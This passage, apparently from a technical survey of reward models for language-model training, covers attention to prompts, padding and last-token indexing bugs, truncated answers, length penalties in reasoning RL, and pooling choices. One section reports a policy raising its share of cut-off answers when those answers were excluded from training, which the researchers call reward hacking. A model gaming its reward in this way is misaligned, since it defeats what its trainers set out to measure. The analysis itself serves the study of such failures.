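Removing the first 90% of the prompt lowered performance by 3.52 points, and removing another 7% lowered it by 6.64 more. Most of the useful information was therefore at the end of the prompt, where the user's latest message is. Dou and colleagues confirmed this by having GPT-4o mark which tenths of each long prompt were relevant to judging the answers. Relevant passages occurred throughout but were more common near the end. The first drop was small partly because much of the removed text in this data was not needed.

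Dou and colleagues also measured how the model distributes its attention when it computes the score. Two special tokens, one at the start of the text and one between prompt and answer, received 60% to 89% of the attention, depending on the layer. The text of the prompt received 5% to 22%, and the answer 6% to 20%. They conclude that the model pays too little attention to the prompt, but the answer received no more. Under causal attention, the special token after the prompt can hold information from the whole prompt, so attention to that token may be an indirect way of using the prompt.

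Changing the prompt provides better evidence that a reward model neglects it. In one example, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and an answer about meal planning scores 3.06. When the user instead asked about reducing environmental impact, the same answer still scored 2.91. In a dataset where a change of scenario reverses which of two answers is better, the reward model failed to reverse its preference in 81% of cases. By contrast, the mathematics models reacted strongly to changed numbers. The task may explain the difference, since a wrong number directly contradicts a calculation, while an answer about diet is still loosely relevant to a question about the environment.

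The proposed remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − (β/2)(Z_chosen + Z_rejected) + (γ/2)(J_chosen + J_rejected).

Z is the average attention from the final token to the relevant parts of the prompt, which a language model identifies beforehand. J measures how unevenly that attention is spread, so that the reward model cannot raise Z by concentrating on a few words. The constants β and γ set the strength of the two terms.

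On four test sets outside the training data, AttnRM raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 60.7%. It made a larger difference in policy training, where GPT-4o preferred summaries from the policy trained with AttnRM in 62% of cases and those from a policy trained with the standard reward model in 29%. Each such comparison used only 100 prompts, and all the experiments started from one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

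### Whether early or late content decides the score

Training on the openings of answers can work well even if a finished reward model needs the ending. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models on full answers from the same Skywork data that Qi and colleagues used, then read the models' scores halfway through each answer. In a causal model, this is equivalent to scoring an answer whose second half is missing. Across seven base models, accuracy was between 48% and 60% at the midpoint and between 84% and 94% at the end.

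The first half still contained much of the information needed. Nikulkov trained further models with an extra penalty that pulls the score at every position towards the final score. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, reached 88.9% accuracy at the midpoint and 93.6% at the end. Guessing gives 50%, so the model achieved almost nine tenths of its final improvement over guessing from the first half alone. The ordinary models could not use that information because they had been trained only on the score at the end.

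Part of the midpoint accuracy may again come from length, because half of a long answer is still longer than half of a short one. Even so, the result resolves most of the apparent conflict. Qi and colleagues showed that openings contain enough information to train on. If accuracy drops sharply when the ending is removed at scoring, the reward model may never have learned to score partial text, even if the ending adds little information.

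This explanation fits the mathematics results less well. A process reward model learns to score partial solutions, so it should be able to handle a missing ending, but cutting the ending hides any errors in the later steps. A calculation can go wrong on its last line, whereas the opening of a chat response often shows whether it addresses the request.

Endings may therefore matter more in mathematics than in chat, but the category results from Qi and colleagues do not confirm it. With two of their three main datasets, training on half-answers improved reasoning and hurt chat, the opposite of what one might expect. Those reward models scored complete solutions during the test, so the result reflects what they learned, not which part of a solution determined its score. A direct comparison would use the same reward model to score chat answers and mathematical solutions with the same share of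 each removed.

The size of a score change is also a poor guide to its effect on rankings. If three solutions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a deletion that lowers each score by 0.3 leaves the ranking unchanged. But if two solutions score 0.62 and 0.60, a deletion that changes these to 0.60 and 0.61 reverses their order. The large score changes that Xu and colleagues found are therefore consistent with the modest losses in their best-of-N results.

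A shift that affects all answers to a prompt equally can still distort comparisons between answers to different prompts, such as those used to filter training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this by subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking of answers within each prompt unchanged. But when they kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts in the HelpSteer dataset, the subtraction replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers, depending on the reward model. For all six reward models in the main analysis, the new selection had lower human ratings, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A length limit that cuts text from long prompts but not short ones could cause the same kind of shift.

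## Reading the score at the last token

Nikulkov's ordinary reward models did little better than guessing when they scored answers at the halfway point, because training had fitted their scores only at the final token. A program that uses last-token pooling therefore has to find that position in every text in a batch, and it still returns a score if it picks a different one.

### What the other positions contain

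A reward model starts as a language model with a new scoring layer. Huang and colleagues initialize that layer's weights with small random numbers, so before training the scores are meaningless at every position. Training then compares the two answers only by w · h_e + b, where e is the position of the end token. Because the end token attends to earlier positions, training changes their hidden states too, but only through their effect on the end token's score. The loss has no term containing w · h_i for an earlier position i, so nothing trains that number to be a sensible score.

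Programs often compute a score at every position, even though they use only one. In Hugging Face's code for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, the scoring layer runs over every position in the batch, and the program then picks one result per text. Huang and colleagues print a row of these values for a summary of a Reddit post. A 1-billion-parameter policy wrote the summary, and a reward model of the same size scored it. The table shows seven of the values, three from the beginning and four from the end.

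| Token | Be | with | for | me | alone | ? | end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −4.87 | −5.85 | −7.04 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Only the last value, 0.65, is the score. Huang and colleagues found that values at ordinary tokens were "almost always negative" for all their policies and reward models. The sign of these values matters less than the gap between them and the score, because changing the constant b would shift every value in the row equally.

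Reading the score before the last token can change it by a large amount. On validation data, the scores of the 1-billion-parameter reward models had a standard deviation of about 1.66. Reading this summary's score one position early, at the question mark, would lower it by 0.41, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading it at "alone" would lower it by 2.48, and at "for" by 7.69, more than four standard deviations. This is a single example, and other reward models may have a different pattern.

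If the error lowered every answer's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. The error does harm when the program reads one answer's score at the right position and its competitor's at a wrong one, or reads both at wrong positions with unrelated values.

Huang and colleagues train the policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a value model to predict, at every token, how much reward the finished answer will bring. They start the value model as a copy of the reward model, so at first it also gives mostly negative values at ordinary tokens. Training then fits the value model's predictions at every position, which reward model training did not do.

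A reward model can read the reward at a token other than an end token, as long as training and scoring use the same position. Huang and colleagues mention a remark by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's newer GPT systems read the reward at a special token reserved for that purpose.

### Three rules for finding the position

Suppose a row has T tokens, numbered from 0 as t_0, …, t_(T−1), and some of them are the padding token P. Software has used three rules to choose the position i at which to read the score.

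**First padding token minus one:**

i = (min{ j : t_j = P } − 1) mod T

**Number of real tokens minus one:**

i = #{ j : t_j ≠ P } − 1

**Rightmost non-padding token:**

i = max{ j : t_j ≠ P }

Huang and colleagues use the first rule, as did the Gemma 2 classifier until 2025. If the row has no padding, the search in the Gemma 2 code returns 0. Subtracting one gives −1, which "mod T" turns into T − 1, the last position. The classifier for BioGPT, a biomedical language model, used the second rule until 2026. Lambert's textbook and *reward-lens* apply the same rule to the attention mask. Hugging Face's current code uses the third rule.

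The table applies the rules to rows of eight tokens, with a padding token that never occurs in the text itself.

| Row | Last real token | First padding minus one | Count minus one | Rightmost non-padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight real tokens | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Five real, then three padding | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Three padding, then five real | 7 | 7 | **4** | 7 |
| Two padding, five real, one padding | 6 | **7** | **4** | 6 |

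In the third row, padding fills indices 0 to 2 and the text fills indices 3 to 7. The count rule computes 5 − 1 = 4, the index of the second real token, so under causal attention the last three tokens do not affect the score.

The first rule works with left padding because the "mod T" makes the index wrap around. The rule finds padding at index 0, subtracts one and wraps to the last position. According to a comment in the Gemma 2 code, the "mod T" is there to handle rows without padding in a way that also works in ONNX, a format for moving models between programs. The correct result under left padding may therefore be a side effect.

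Suppose a row has p padding tokens on the left, followed by n real ones. The count rule reads the score at real token number n − p, counting from 1, or at a padding token if p is at least n. In a batch padded to 1,000 tokens, it would read a 900-token text at its 800th token and a 600-token text at its 200th. If the 600-token text begins with a 300-token prompt, the score is read inside the prompt, so no word of the answer can change it. A text of 500 tokens or fewer is read at a padding token before the text, where the hidden state contains nothing about the text.

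Only the longest text in the batch has no padding, so it is the only one whose score is read at the end of the text. If the reward model had learned its scores with right padding and showed the pattern in the summary above, the longest text would gain several points over the others. In a batch of two answers to one prompt, the longer answer would then usually win. This would look like length bias but would come entirely from an indexing error. This result is derived from the rule, not observed.

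Padding on both sides, as in the fourth row, is normal in policy training. Huang and colleagues pad prompts on the left to 512 tokens and let the policy generate 53 more. The program then replaces everything after the end token with padding. If a prompt has 400 tokens and its answer has 30, including the end token, the text occupies indices 112 to 541, so the score should be read at 541. The first rule returns 564 when applied to the whole row, which is the index of a padding token. The count rule returns 429, which is in the prompt.

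The first rule works here if the program starts its search after the prompt. Huang and colleagues probably found the right token in both layouts, because their largest model's average score hardly changed when they switched the padding side. Frequent errors of several points would most likely have changed that average.

### When the end token doubles as padding

The rules that compare token numbers assume that padding differs from text. Many setups break this assumption by using the end token as padding. Some language models have no padding token in their vocabulary. The original Llama 2, for instance, marks padding with the number −1, according to Hugging Face's documentation. Hugging Face's classifiers stop with an error if a user passes more than one text without defining a padding token. Defining the end token as padding avoids the error. Huang and colleagues say this practice is common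 but advise against it.

The next table shows what each rule does in that case. The single answer has four words and an end token. The conversation has two turns, each with one word from the user, one word of reply and an end token. Because the attention mask still distinguishes padding from a real end token, the two ways of counting now give different results.

| Row | Final end token | First padding minus one | Count by token number | Count by mask | Rightmost non-padding |
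|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no padding | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Single answer, three padding on the right | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Single answer, three padding on the left | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Conversation, no padding | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Conversation, two padding on the right | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Conversation, two padding on the left | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

These indices come from the code, not from reported faults. For a single answer with right padding, three of the rules read the score at the last word, one position before the end token. This does no harm if the program used the same rule in training, because training then fitted the score at that position. If the model was trained to carry its score at the end token, these rules would read it one position early.

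Left padding makes the first rule inconsistent. The rule takes a padded answer's score at the end token, but it takes the score of the longest answer in the batch, which has no padding, at the last word. The same text can therefore get different scores depending on which other texts are in the batch.

The problem is more serious in conversations. Without padding or with padding on the right, the first rule finds the end token that closes the first reply and reads the score at the token before it, so nothing said later affects the score. Preference pairs often differ only in the final reply, so both texts would get exactly the same score. The model learns nothing from such a pair, just as it learns nothing from two answers that truncation has made identical. The count by token number does no better, since it lands on the user's second message.

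The rightmost rule gives the last word of the final reply in all six rows. It misses the end token but is consistent, so a model trained and used with this rule has its score in the right place. A rule based on the mask would find the end token itself. If m_j is 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding,

i = max{ j : m_j = 1 }

gives the correct position in every row of both tables. This requires a mask that records where the program added padding. If the program builds the mask afterwards by comparing token numbers, the confusion returns.

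Hugging Face has already made a similar change in its text generation code, which used to warn users about right padding whenever a row ended in the padding token. The check gave false warnings for Qwen3, where the padding token has the same ID as another special token. *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* made the check use the attention mask where one is available. This change does not affect how classifiers find the scoring position.

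Sharing the token can also lengthen answers without involving the reward model. During ordinary fine-tuning, programs exclude padding from the loss. If the end token counts as padding, they exclude it too, and the policy never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues warn that this could worsen RLHF models' existing tendency to write longer outputs. They use a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end summaries. When answers grow longer during training, a developer should check this setting before blaming the reward model.

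### The repairs in Hugging Face Transformers

Transformers is Hugging Face's library for running and training language models. People who train reward models with it normally use its sequence classifiers. These were designed to sort texts into categories, but they return a single score when set to one category. An error in how these classifiers find the last token can therefore affect many reward models.

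*Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) replaced the position rule in January 2025. The work started with Gemma and spread to all the library's sequence classifiers, including the TensorFlow versions. The change shipped in version 4.49.0 on 17 February 2025, according to Hugging Face's *release notes* (2025). Hugging Face listed it among well over a hundred bug fixes and improvements, not under breaking changes, so users had little reason to expect different scores after upgrading.

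The new rule takes the rightmost non-padding token. Hugging Face (2025) implements it in the shared classifier code by multiplying each position's index by 1 for ordinary tokens and by 0 for padding, then taking the position with the largest product. According to a comment in the code, this is meant to handle both left and right padding.

The old Gemma 2 code worked correctly when a row had padding on only one side and the padding token did not occur in the text. It failed when a row had padding on both sides. It also failed when a conversation contained the padding token, unless the row began with padding. Both problems could affect Gemma 2 classifiers in versions before 4.49.0. The same update changed other classifiers, but the titles of the individual changes don't show which rule each classifier used before.

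The new code still compares token IDs and ignores the mask at this step, so it skips an end token that doubles as padding. If a program passes embedding vectors instead of token IDs, the classifier logs a warning and takes the last position in the row, even if that is padding. If a row contains only padding, like the one jdebaer reported in TRL, the rule returns index 0 without an error.

The 2025 update missed BioGPT, and Sun replaced the count rule in its classifier in June 2026. According to the description of the fix, it was the last classifier of its kind still using that rule. Under left padding, both the scores and the loss had been wrong, so anyone who trained that way would have fitted the scoring layer at positions that shifted with the amount of padding.

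BioGPT avoids the fault by default because its tokenizer pads on the right. But a user asking about this on Hugging Face's forum, in *BioGPT error with right padding*, had received a warning that right padding could spoil generated text. Anyone who switched to left padding because of the warning and then used the same tokenizer for classification would have run into the fault.

Neither fix includes the name of a reward model whose published scores were wrong. Showing that a model's scores were wrong would require knowing the library version, padding side and padding token used in both training and evaluation.

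### End tokens lost through truncation

Even a correct rule for finding the end token fails if that token has been removed. The maintainers of RewardBench describe this problem in Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*. They found it while investigating why results changed with the batch size, when they printed the token numbers of five texts prepared for a reward model based on Mistral-7B. In this model's vocabulary, 1 marks the start of a text, and 2 is both the end token and the padding token.

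Three of the rows began with padding and ended in 2, as they should. The other two filled the whole width and ended in 970 and 473, both ordinary tokens. The tokenizer had truncated these texts on the right and had not added an end token, although the maintainers had turned on the setting for it. Both rows also began with two start tokens. Hugging Face's guide to chat templates warns against inserting special tokens twice, which may be what happened here.

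Interconnects concludes that in this situation reward models "won't know where to predict the reward", but the program still reads a score. Under the old rule, it reads the score at the last position of any row that contains no 2. The two cut texts would therefore get their scores at an ordinary word or word fragment, while the three shorter texts would get theirs at the end token. The batch would mix scores from trained and untrained positions, with the longest texts scored at the untrained ones.

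The post does not measure how much this changed the scores. If the Mistral-based model behaved like the reward model in the summary example, truncated texts would lose between a fraction of a point and several points. Long answers would lose the most points overall because they exceed the limit more often. This would work against the more familiar bias toward long answers and could hide part of it on a benchmark. If both answers exceeded the limit, truncation would instead add noise, since each score would depend on the word where the cut fell.

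The February 2025 fix would change where the score is read in the other three rows. Each ends in token 28723, probably a full stop, followed by the end token, 2, which is also the tokenizer's padding token. If the model's configuration has the same padding token, the old version of Transformers would read the score at the end token. The new version uses the rightmost token that isn't padding, so it would read the score one position earlier, at 28723. Which version is right depends on where training placed the score. This result is also derived from the code, and because the position can change between versions, any report of reward model results should include the library version.

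The RewardBench maintainers responded by turning off truncation and switching to left padding. They report that the two changes together made the results vary less, so it is unclear how much of the earlier variation came from missing end tokens. Without truncation, a long text keeps its end token, but the model may have to score a text longer than any it was trained on.

A program that enforces a length limit can cut the text one token short of the limit and then add the end token. OpenRLHF does something similar when it replaces the last token with the end token after a cut. The score is then read at the end token, as in training, although the text before it may still break off mid-sentence. Huang and colleagues instead give answers without an end token a fixed low score during policy training.

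Interconnects notes that forcing the tokenizer to add an end token sometimes produces two in a row, and expects this to cause small problems at most. If the padding token is different from the end token and padding is on the right, all three rules read the score at the second end token, though training may have placed it at the first.

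## Answers cut off before they are finished

An end token can also be missing because the policy never wrote one. Developers cap the number of tokens a policy may generate, and an answer that reaches the cap stops there. This generation limit is separate from the reward model's length limit. For example, a policy that may write 1,000 tokens might end its answer after 400. That answer is complete, but if the reward model reads only 512 tokens of prompt and answer together, its copy may lose the end. If the policy is still writing at token 1,000, the answer itself is incomplete, and raising the reward model's limit would not help.

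A program that treats unfinished answers differently should look for the end token in the policy's output before any truncation for the reward model. Otherwise, it will mistake finished answers whose end token was cut off for unfinished ones.

A learned reward model still scores an unfinished answer, but the score comes from an ordinary token, where training never fitted it. Huang and colleagues show five summaries of one Reddit post with scores from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. Two of the summaries have no end token. One stops after a complete question and scores 1.35, the second-highest of the five. The other repeats itself, breaks off at "You're in a" and scores −6.72, the lowest. Both scores look plausible, but training does not guarantee that.

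### The fixed score of −1

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper, avoided the problem by replacing the reward model's score with a fixed reward of −1 when a text had no stopping point within a set range of tokens. The policy continued passages from books by 24 tokens, and a continuation got −1 if it had no full stop between tokens 16 and 24. Summaries could have up to 75 tokens and got −1 if they had no line break between tokens 55 and 75. A summary whose only line break came at token 40 also got −1, so the rule did not simply favor short text.

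OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiment seems to have used the end token to determine whether a summary was finished. Huang and colleagues noticed that the released model's summaries always had fewer than 48 tokens and ended with an end token. Based partly on the published code, they suspect that the program sampled 48 tokens every time, discarded any after the first end token, and gave a score of −1 to summaries without one. They say this rule is meant to give every summary a defined score and encourage the policy to write concisely.

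The size of that incentive follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of answers that finish, s their average score, and c the fixed score for the rest. Then

average reward = p·s + (1 − p)·c = c + p·(s − c).

Finishing more often raises the expected reward in proportion to s − c, which is s + 1 under this rule. The rule treats a 20-token summary and a 45-token one alike, because it applies a single penalty at the limit rather than one for each token. But the policy samples words at random, so the exact length of an answer varies, and a policy that tends toward shorter answers is less likely to exceed the limit.

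How severe a penalty of −1 is depends on the scale of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that scores for the starting model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of −1 was therefore one standard deviation below average, and if scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of the starting model's outputs would score lower. Huang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, without rescaling them. Given the standard deviations they report for their three model sizes, −1 is 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations below the average reference summary.

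A fixed score for unfinished answers can be higher than the score for a finished one. For the Reddit post above, the starting policy's finished summary scores −3.42 and the human reference scores −1.66. A summary that ran over the limit would have received −1, which is higher than both. The trained policy's summary scores 2.87, so running over would have lowered its score by 3.87 points. The same fixed score therefore becomes a stronger penalty as the policy improves.

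### Zero reward beyond the limit

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they give a final answer, so they reach generation limits much more often. For mathematics, developers usually replace the learned reward model with a rule-based checker, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. A solution that breaks off early normally contains no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong.

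Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, used this deliberately to shorten reasoning. For a limit of L tokens, their reward is

R = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers lowered the token limit L in stages from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average length on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. QwQ-32B, a larger model, went from 8,763 tokens to 4,494 and lost 3.2 points of accuracy. The researchers also stated the limit in the prompt and picked the checkpoint that wrote the least without losing too much accuracy on older problems, so the limit was not the only cause of the shorter answers. The smaller model learned to write less, but not to stay under 2,000 tokens. It still averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME,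 a hard US mathematics competition, when the test allowed it.

The same pressure arises when developers set a limit only to save computing time. *PAEC* (2026) reports a run with a 3,072-token limit in which about a tenth of the answers hit the limit at first and fewer did later.

With c = 0, the formula for the average reward becomes p·s, where s is now the accuracy of the finished answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) derives this product and shows its effect in training. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40% of answers were cut off at the start of training. Over the first 100 steps, overall training accuracy rose while the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply. Suppose, for example, that a policy finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 42%. If it later finishes 90% but gets only 55% of those right, its overall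 accuracy still rises to 49.5%.

### Leaving unfinished answers out

A zero for a cut-off answer can punish sound reasoning. Many of these systems use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and turns their rewards into advantages:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has 16 answers. Four are finished and correct, eight are finished and wrong, and four are cut off but would have been correct. The table shows the advantages that result from four ways of handling the cut-off answers.

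| Treatment | Finished and correct | Finished and wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, so all answers finish | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Zero reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Left out of both the average and the update | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Counted as zero in the average, left out of the update | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

If the four promising answers get zero reward, the policy learns to avoid them as strongly as the eight wrong ones. Leaving them out removes this error, but it also removes the penalty for running over the length limit.

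The Skywork researchers tested the last three treatments. When they left unfinished answers out entirely, finished answers became more accurate, but the share of cut-off answers rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. They call this "a form of reward hacking". Counting unfinished answers in the average gave results between those of the other two treatments. This fits the table, where the advantages of the finished answers add up to more than zero under this treatment, so the update still favors finishing.

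All three policies reached the same accuracy when the test allowed about 32,000 tokens. Zero reward also made answers shorter, so the researchers kept it. The shortening was reversible, since both length and accuracy increased when they raised the limit in later stages.

Other groups benefited from leaving out unfinished answers, mostly at tight limits. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on training models for mathematics and code, found that leaving them out clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, but that keeping them in gave better results at 32,000. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, also found substantial benefits from leaving them out at 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, doing so had a limited effect and led the policy to write longer answers. This is probably because a tight limit cuts off many solutions that would have succeeded, while a generous one mainly cuts off unproductive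 text.

### A penalty that grows near the limit

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used two of these ideas. They first left cut-off answers out of the loss, then added a penalty that starts before the limit. If |y| is the answer's length, the penalty is

- 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache;
- ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max;
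- −1, if |y| > L_max.

With L_max set to 20,480 tokens and L_cache to 4,096, the penalty begins at 16,384 tokens. An answer of 18,432 tokens gets a penalty of (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5. The program adds this to the checker's score, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, so the total is 0.5 if the answer is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong.

A correct answer never scores below 0, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. The reward still drops abruptly at the limit. A correct answer that ends on the last permitted token gets 0, while one that needs one more token is cut off without a final answer and gets −2. The slope gives the policy an incentive to finish before reaching the limit.

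The researchers added their techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + cut-off answers left out | 36 | +6 |
| + more room to raise the probability of rare tokens | 38 | +2 |
| + penalty near the limit | 41 | +3 |
| + equal weight for every token in the loss | 42 | +1 |
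| + prompts with all answers right or all wrong discarded | 50 | +8 |

The two changes in how training treats long answers account for nine of the 20 points. Each gain depends on the order in which the changes were added, so the penalty's three points are what it added on top of the filter. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Repeated attempts reduce the randomness from sampling answers but not the differences between training runs.

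Other developers also rank overlong answers below wrong ones. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) does so by giving overlong answers a reward of −1.

### A cut-off as a length reward

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, put these methods into one formula:

R̂(x, y) = C(y) + λ(y)·S(y).

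C is a reward for correctness, S a reward that depends on length, and λ a switch or weight. A plain cut-off at L_T tokens is the special case with C = 0, λ = 1 and

S(y) = R(x, y) if |y| ≤ L_T, and ρ if |y| > L_T,

where R is the checker's usual reward and ρ the reward for a wrong answer. Setting C to zero looks odd, but the correctness reward has only moved into S. The same reward can be written as

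R(x, y) − [R(x, y) − ρ] · 1{|y| > L_T},

where the last factor is 1 for overlong answers and 0 for others. The bracket is the length penalty. In this study a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −0.5, so going over the limit costs 1.5 points if the answer would have been correct and nothing if it would have been wrong.

Truncation therefore mainly affects problems that need long solutions. Before training, more than 75% of the model's answers on AIME exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500. Training with a limit of 4,096 tokens lowered accuracy by 9.7 points on AIME and 6.2 on MATH500. Liu and colleagues instead set the generation limit high enough that it rarely cuts answers off, and give correct answers a bonus of 0.5 if they stay under a target length. Longer correct answers still receive the full point. A version that adapts the target during training and to each problem's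 difficulty raised AIME accuracy by 6.1 points while using 63% fewer tokens.

The token limit alone does not determine how strong the pressure to shorten answers is. Liu and colleagues' 4,096-token run and the 4,000-token run in *ThinkPrune* started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and used the same four benchmarks. The first ended at 1,646 tokens and 49.4% accuracy, and the second at 5,232 tokens and 58.2%. The runs differed in training data, rewards and checkpoint choice, among other things.

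In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) blame the training algorithm for the lost accuracy. At the start of their runs at NVIDIA, all 16 answers got zero reward on nearly half the prompts, mostly because they were too long. Such prompts give GRPO no training signal. The researchers kept the plain cut-off but discarded prompts whose answers all got the same reward, normalized advantages across the whole batch, and let rare tokens gain probability faster. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote over 70% less without losing accuracy.

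### From checkers to learned reward models

All these reasoning results come from rule-based checkers. Only the −1 rule involves a learned reward model. Huang and colleagues say one purpose of the rule is to shorten answers, but they do not report measuring that effect separately.

The formula c + p·(s − c) applies to any scorer, as does the risk that a policy will keep writing without stopping if unfinished answers aren't penalized. A checker automatically gives its lowest mark to a solution without a final answer, but a learned reward model gives it an arbitrary score unless the program overrides it. Finished answers also can't score below cut-off ones with a checker, but they can with a learned reward model, whatever constant the developer picks for cut-off answers.

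This bias favors shorter answers, unlike the length bias that reward models learn from preference data. It comes from the generation limit, which changes the rewards in policy training but not the reward model, so a benchmark of finished answers cannot reveal the bias.

A reward model's bias toward long answers and a fixed low score for answers cut off at the token limit can act on the same policy without canceling out. Suppose the reward model adds 0.01 points per token, the limit is 53 tokens, and finished answers average 2 points. Lengthening answers from 30 to 50 tokens gains 0.2 points. If cut-off answers score −1, each one loses 3 points, so the gain disappears if the share of cut-off answers rises by about seven percentage points. The policy would lengthen its answers until the two effects balanced, and answer lengths would cluster just below the limit. The reward model may therefore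 still favor length even if answers stop growing during training. Raising the limit would test this, because a policy constrained by the limit should start writing longer answers again.

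## Last-token, mean and attention pooling compared

A reward model does not have to read its score at a single token. It can also combine the hidden states of many tokens. If a text has T tokens with final hidden states h_1 to h_T, the three common ways to turn them into one vector z are:

**Last-token pooling:**

z = h_T

**Mean pooling:**

z = (h_1 + … + h_T) / T

**Attention pooling:**

z = β_1·h_1 + … + β_T·h_T, with β_t = exp(a · h_t) / Σ_j exp(a · h_j)

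Here a is a vector of learned weights. The shares β_t are positive and add up to one, and each token's share depends on its hidden state. If a is zero, all shares are equal and the result is mean pooling. Some programs pool over only the answer's tokens, while others include the prompt.

Mean pooling largely avoids the errors caused by misidentifying the last token. If an end token is missing, last-token pooling uses a different token's hidden state, while the mean loses only one of its T terms.

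### How the position of a flaw affects the score

With the linear scoring layer r = w · z + b, mean pooling gives

r = (1/T) · Σ_t (w · h_t + b),

which is the average of the scores that the individual tokens would get. Under causal attention, a flaw in the last k tokens cannot change any earlier hidden state, so it changes only k of the T terms. If a 400-token answer ends with a wrong sentence of 20 tokens, 95% of the average stays the same.

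A flaw at the beginning can change every term, because all later tokens can attend to it. Suppose a wrong sentence lowers the score at each of its 20 tokens by 5 points, and the scores at later tokens fall by some fraction of that. The table shows how far the score of the whole answer falls.

| Share of the drop that later tokens keep | Mean pooling, flaw at start | Mean pooling, flaw at end | Last token, flaw at start | Last token, flaw at end |
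|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |
| One fifth | 1.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 5 | 0.25 | 5 | 5 |

The ratio of the drops at the two positions matters more than their size, because training can enlarge the weights w. In this example, mean pooling penalizes the early flaw at least as heavily as the late one, and last-token pooling does the reverse.

A trained model doesn't have to behave this way. With last-token pooling, training encourages attention to carry useful evidence to the last token, so an early error could affect the last hidden state more than the states next to it. Early content may also have little effect on later states, in which case mean pooling would favor neither end.

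Attention pooling can correct the dilution. If a · h_t is 2.94 higher for the 20 wrong tokens than for the other 380, each wrong token gets 19 times the weight of an ordinary one. Together they make up half of the average instead of 5%, wherever they appear. But the model must first learn to recognize such tokens from the preference labels alone.

Many recent reward models replace the linear layer with a small neural network. Each hidden state still has a weight of 1/T in the pooled vector, but the score is no longer exactly an average of token scores.

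### The same reward model with different pooling

In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained reward models that differed only in pooling. They started from the language models Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and trained each on about 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human judgments on real conversations. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

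One version takes the vector of the last non-padding token. Another averages the vectors of all non-padding tokens, including those in the prompt. Both pass the result to the same kind of small scoring network.

The researchers compared these two versions with their own design, AdaJudge, which changes more than the pooling. It adds two or three transformer layers after the base model, called refinement blocks, and computes a separate score from each of the three kinds of pooling. A further network, the router, sets the weights π for combining them:

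r = π_last · s_last + π_mean · s_mean + π_attention · s_attention.

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Pooling | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench average | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Last token | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Mean | 79.4 | 55.3 | 29.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | AdaJudge | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 | 59.8 | 59.4 |
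| Qwen3-4B | Last token | 93.6 | 74.3 | 35.0 | 67.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mean | 91.5 | 75.3 | 41.4 | 69.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AdaJudge | 91.9 | 76.7 | 43.7 | 70.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 93.1 | 73.9 | 34.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 |
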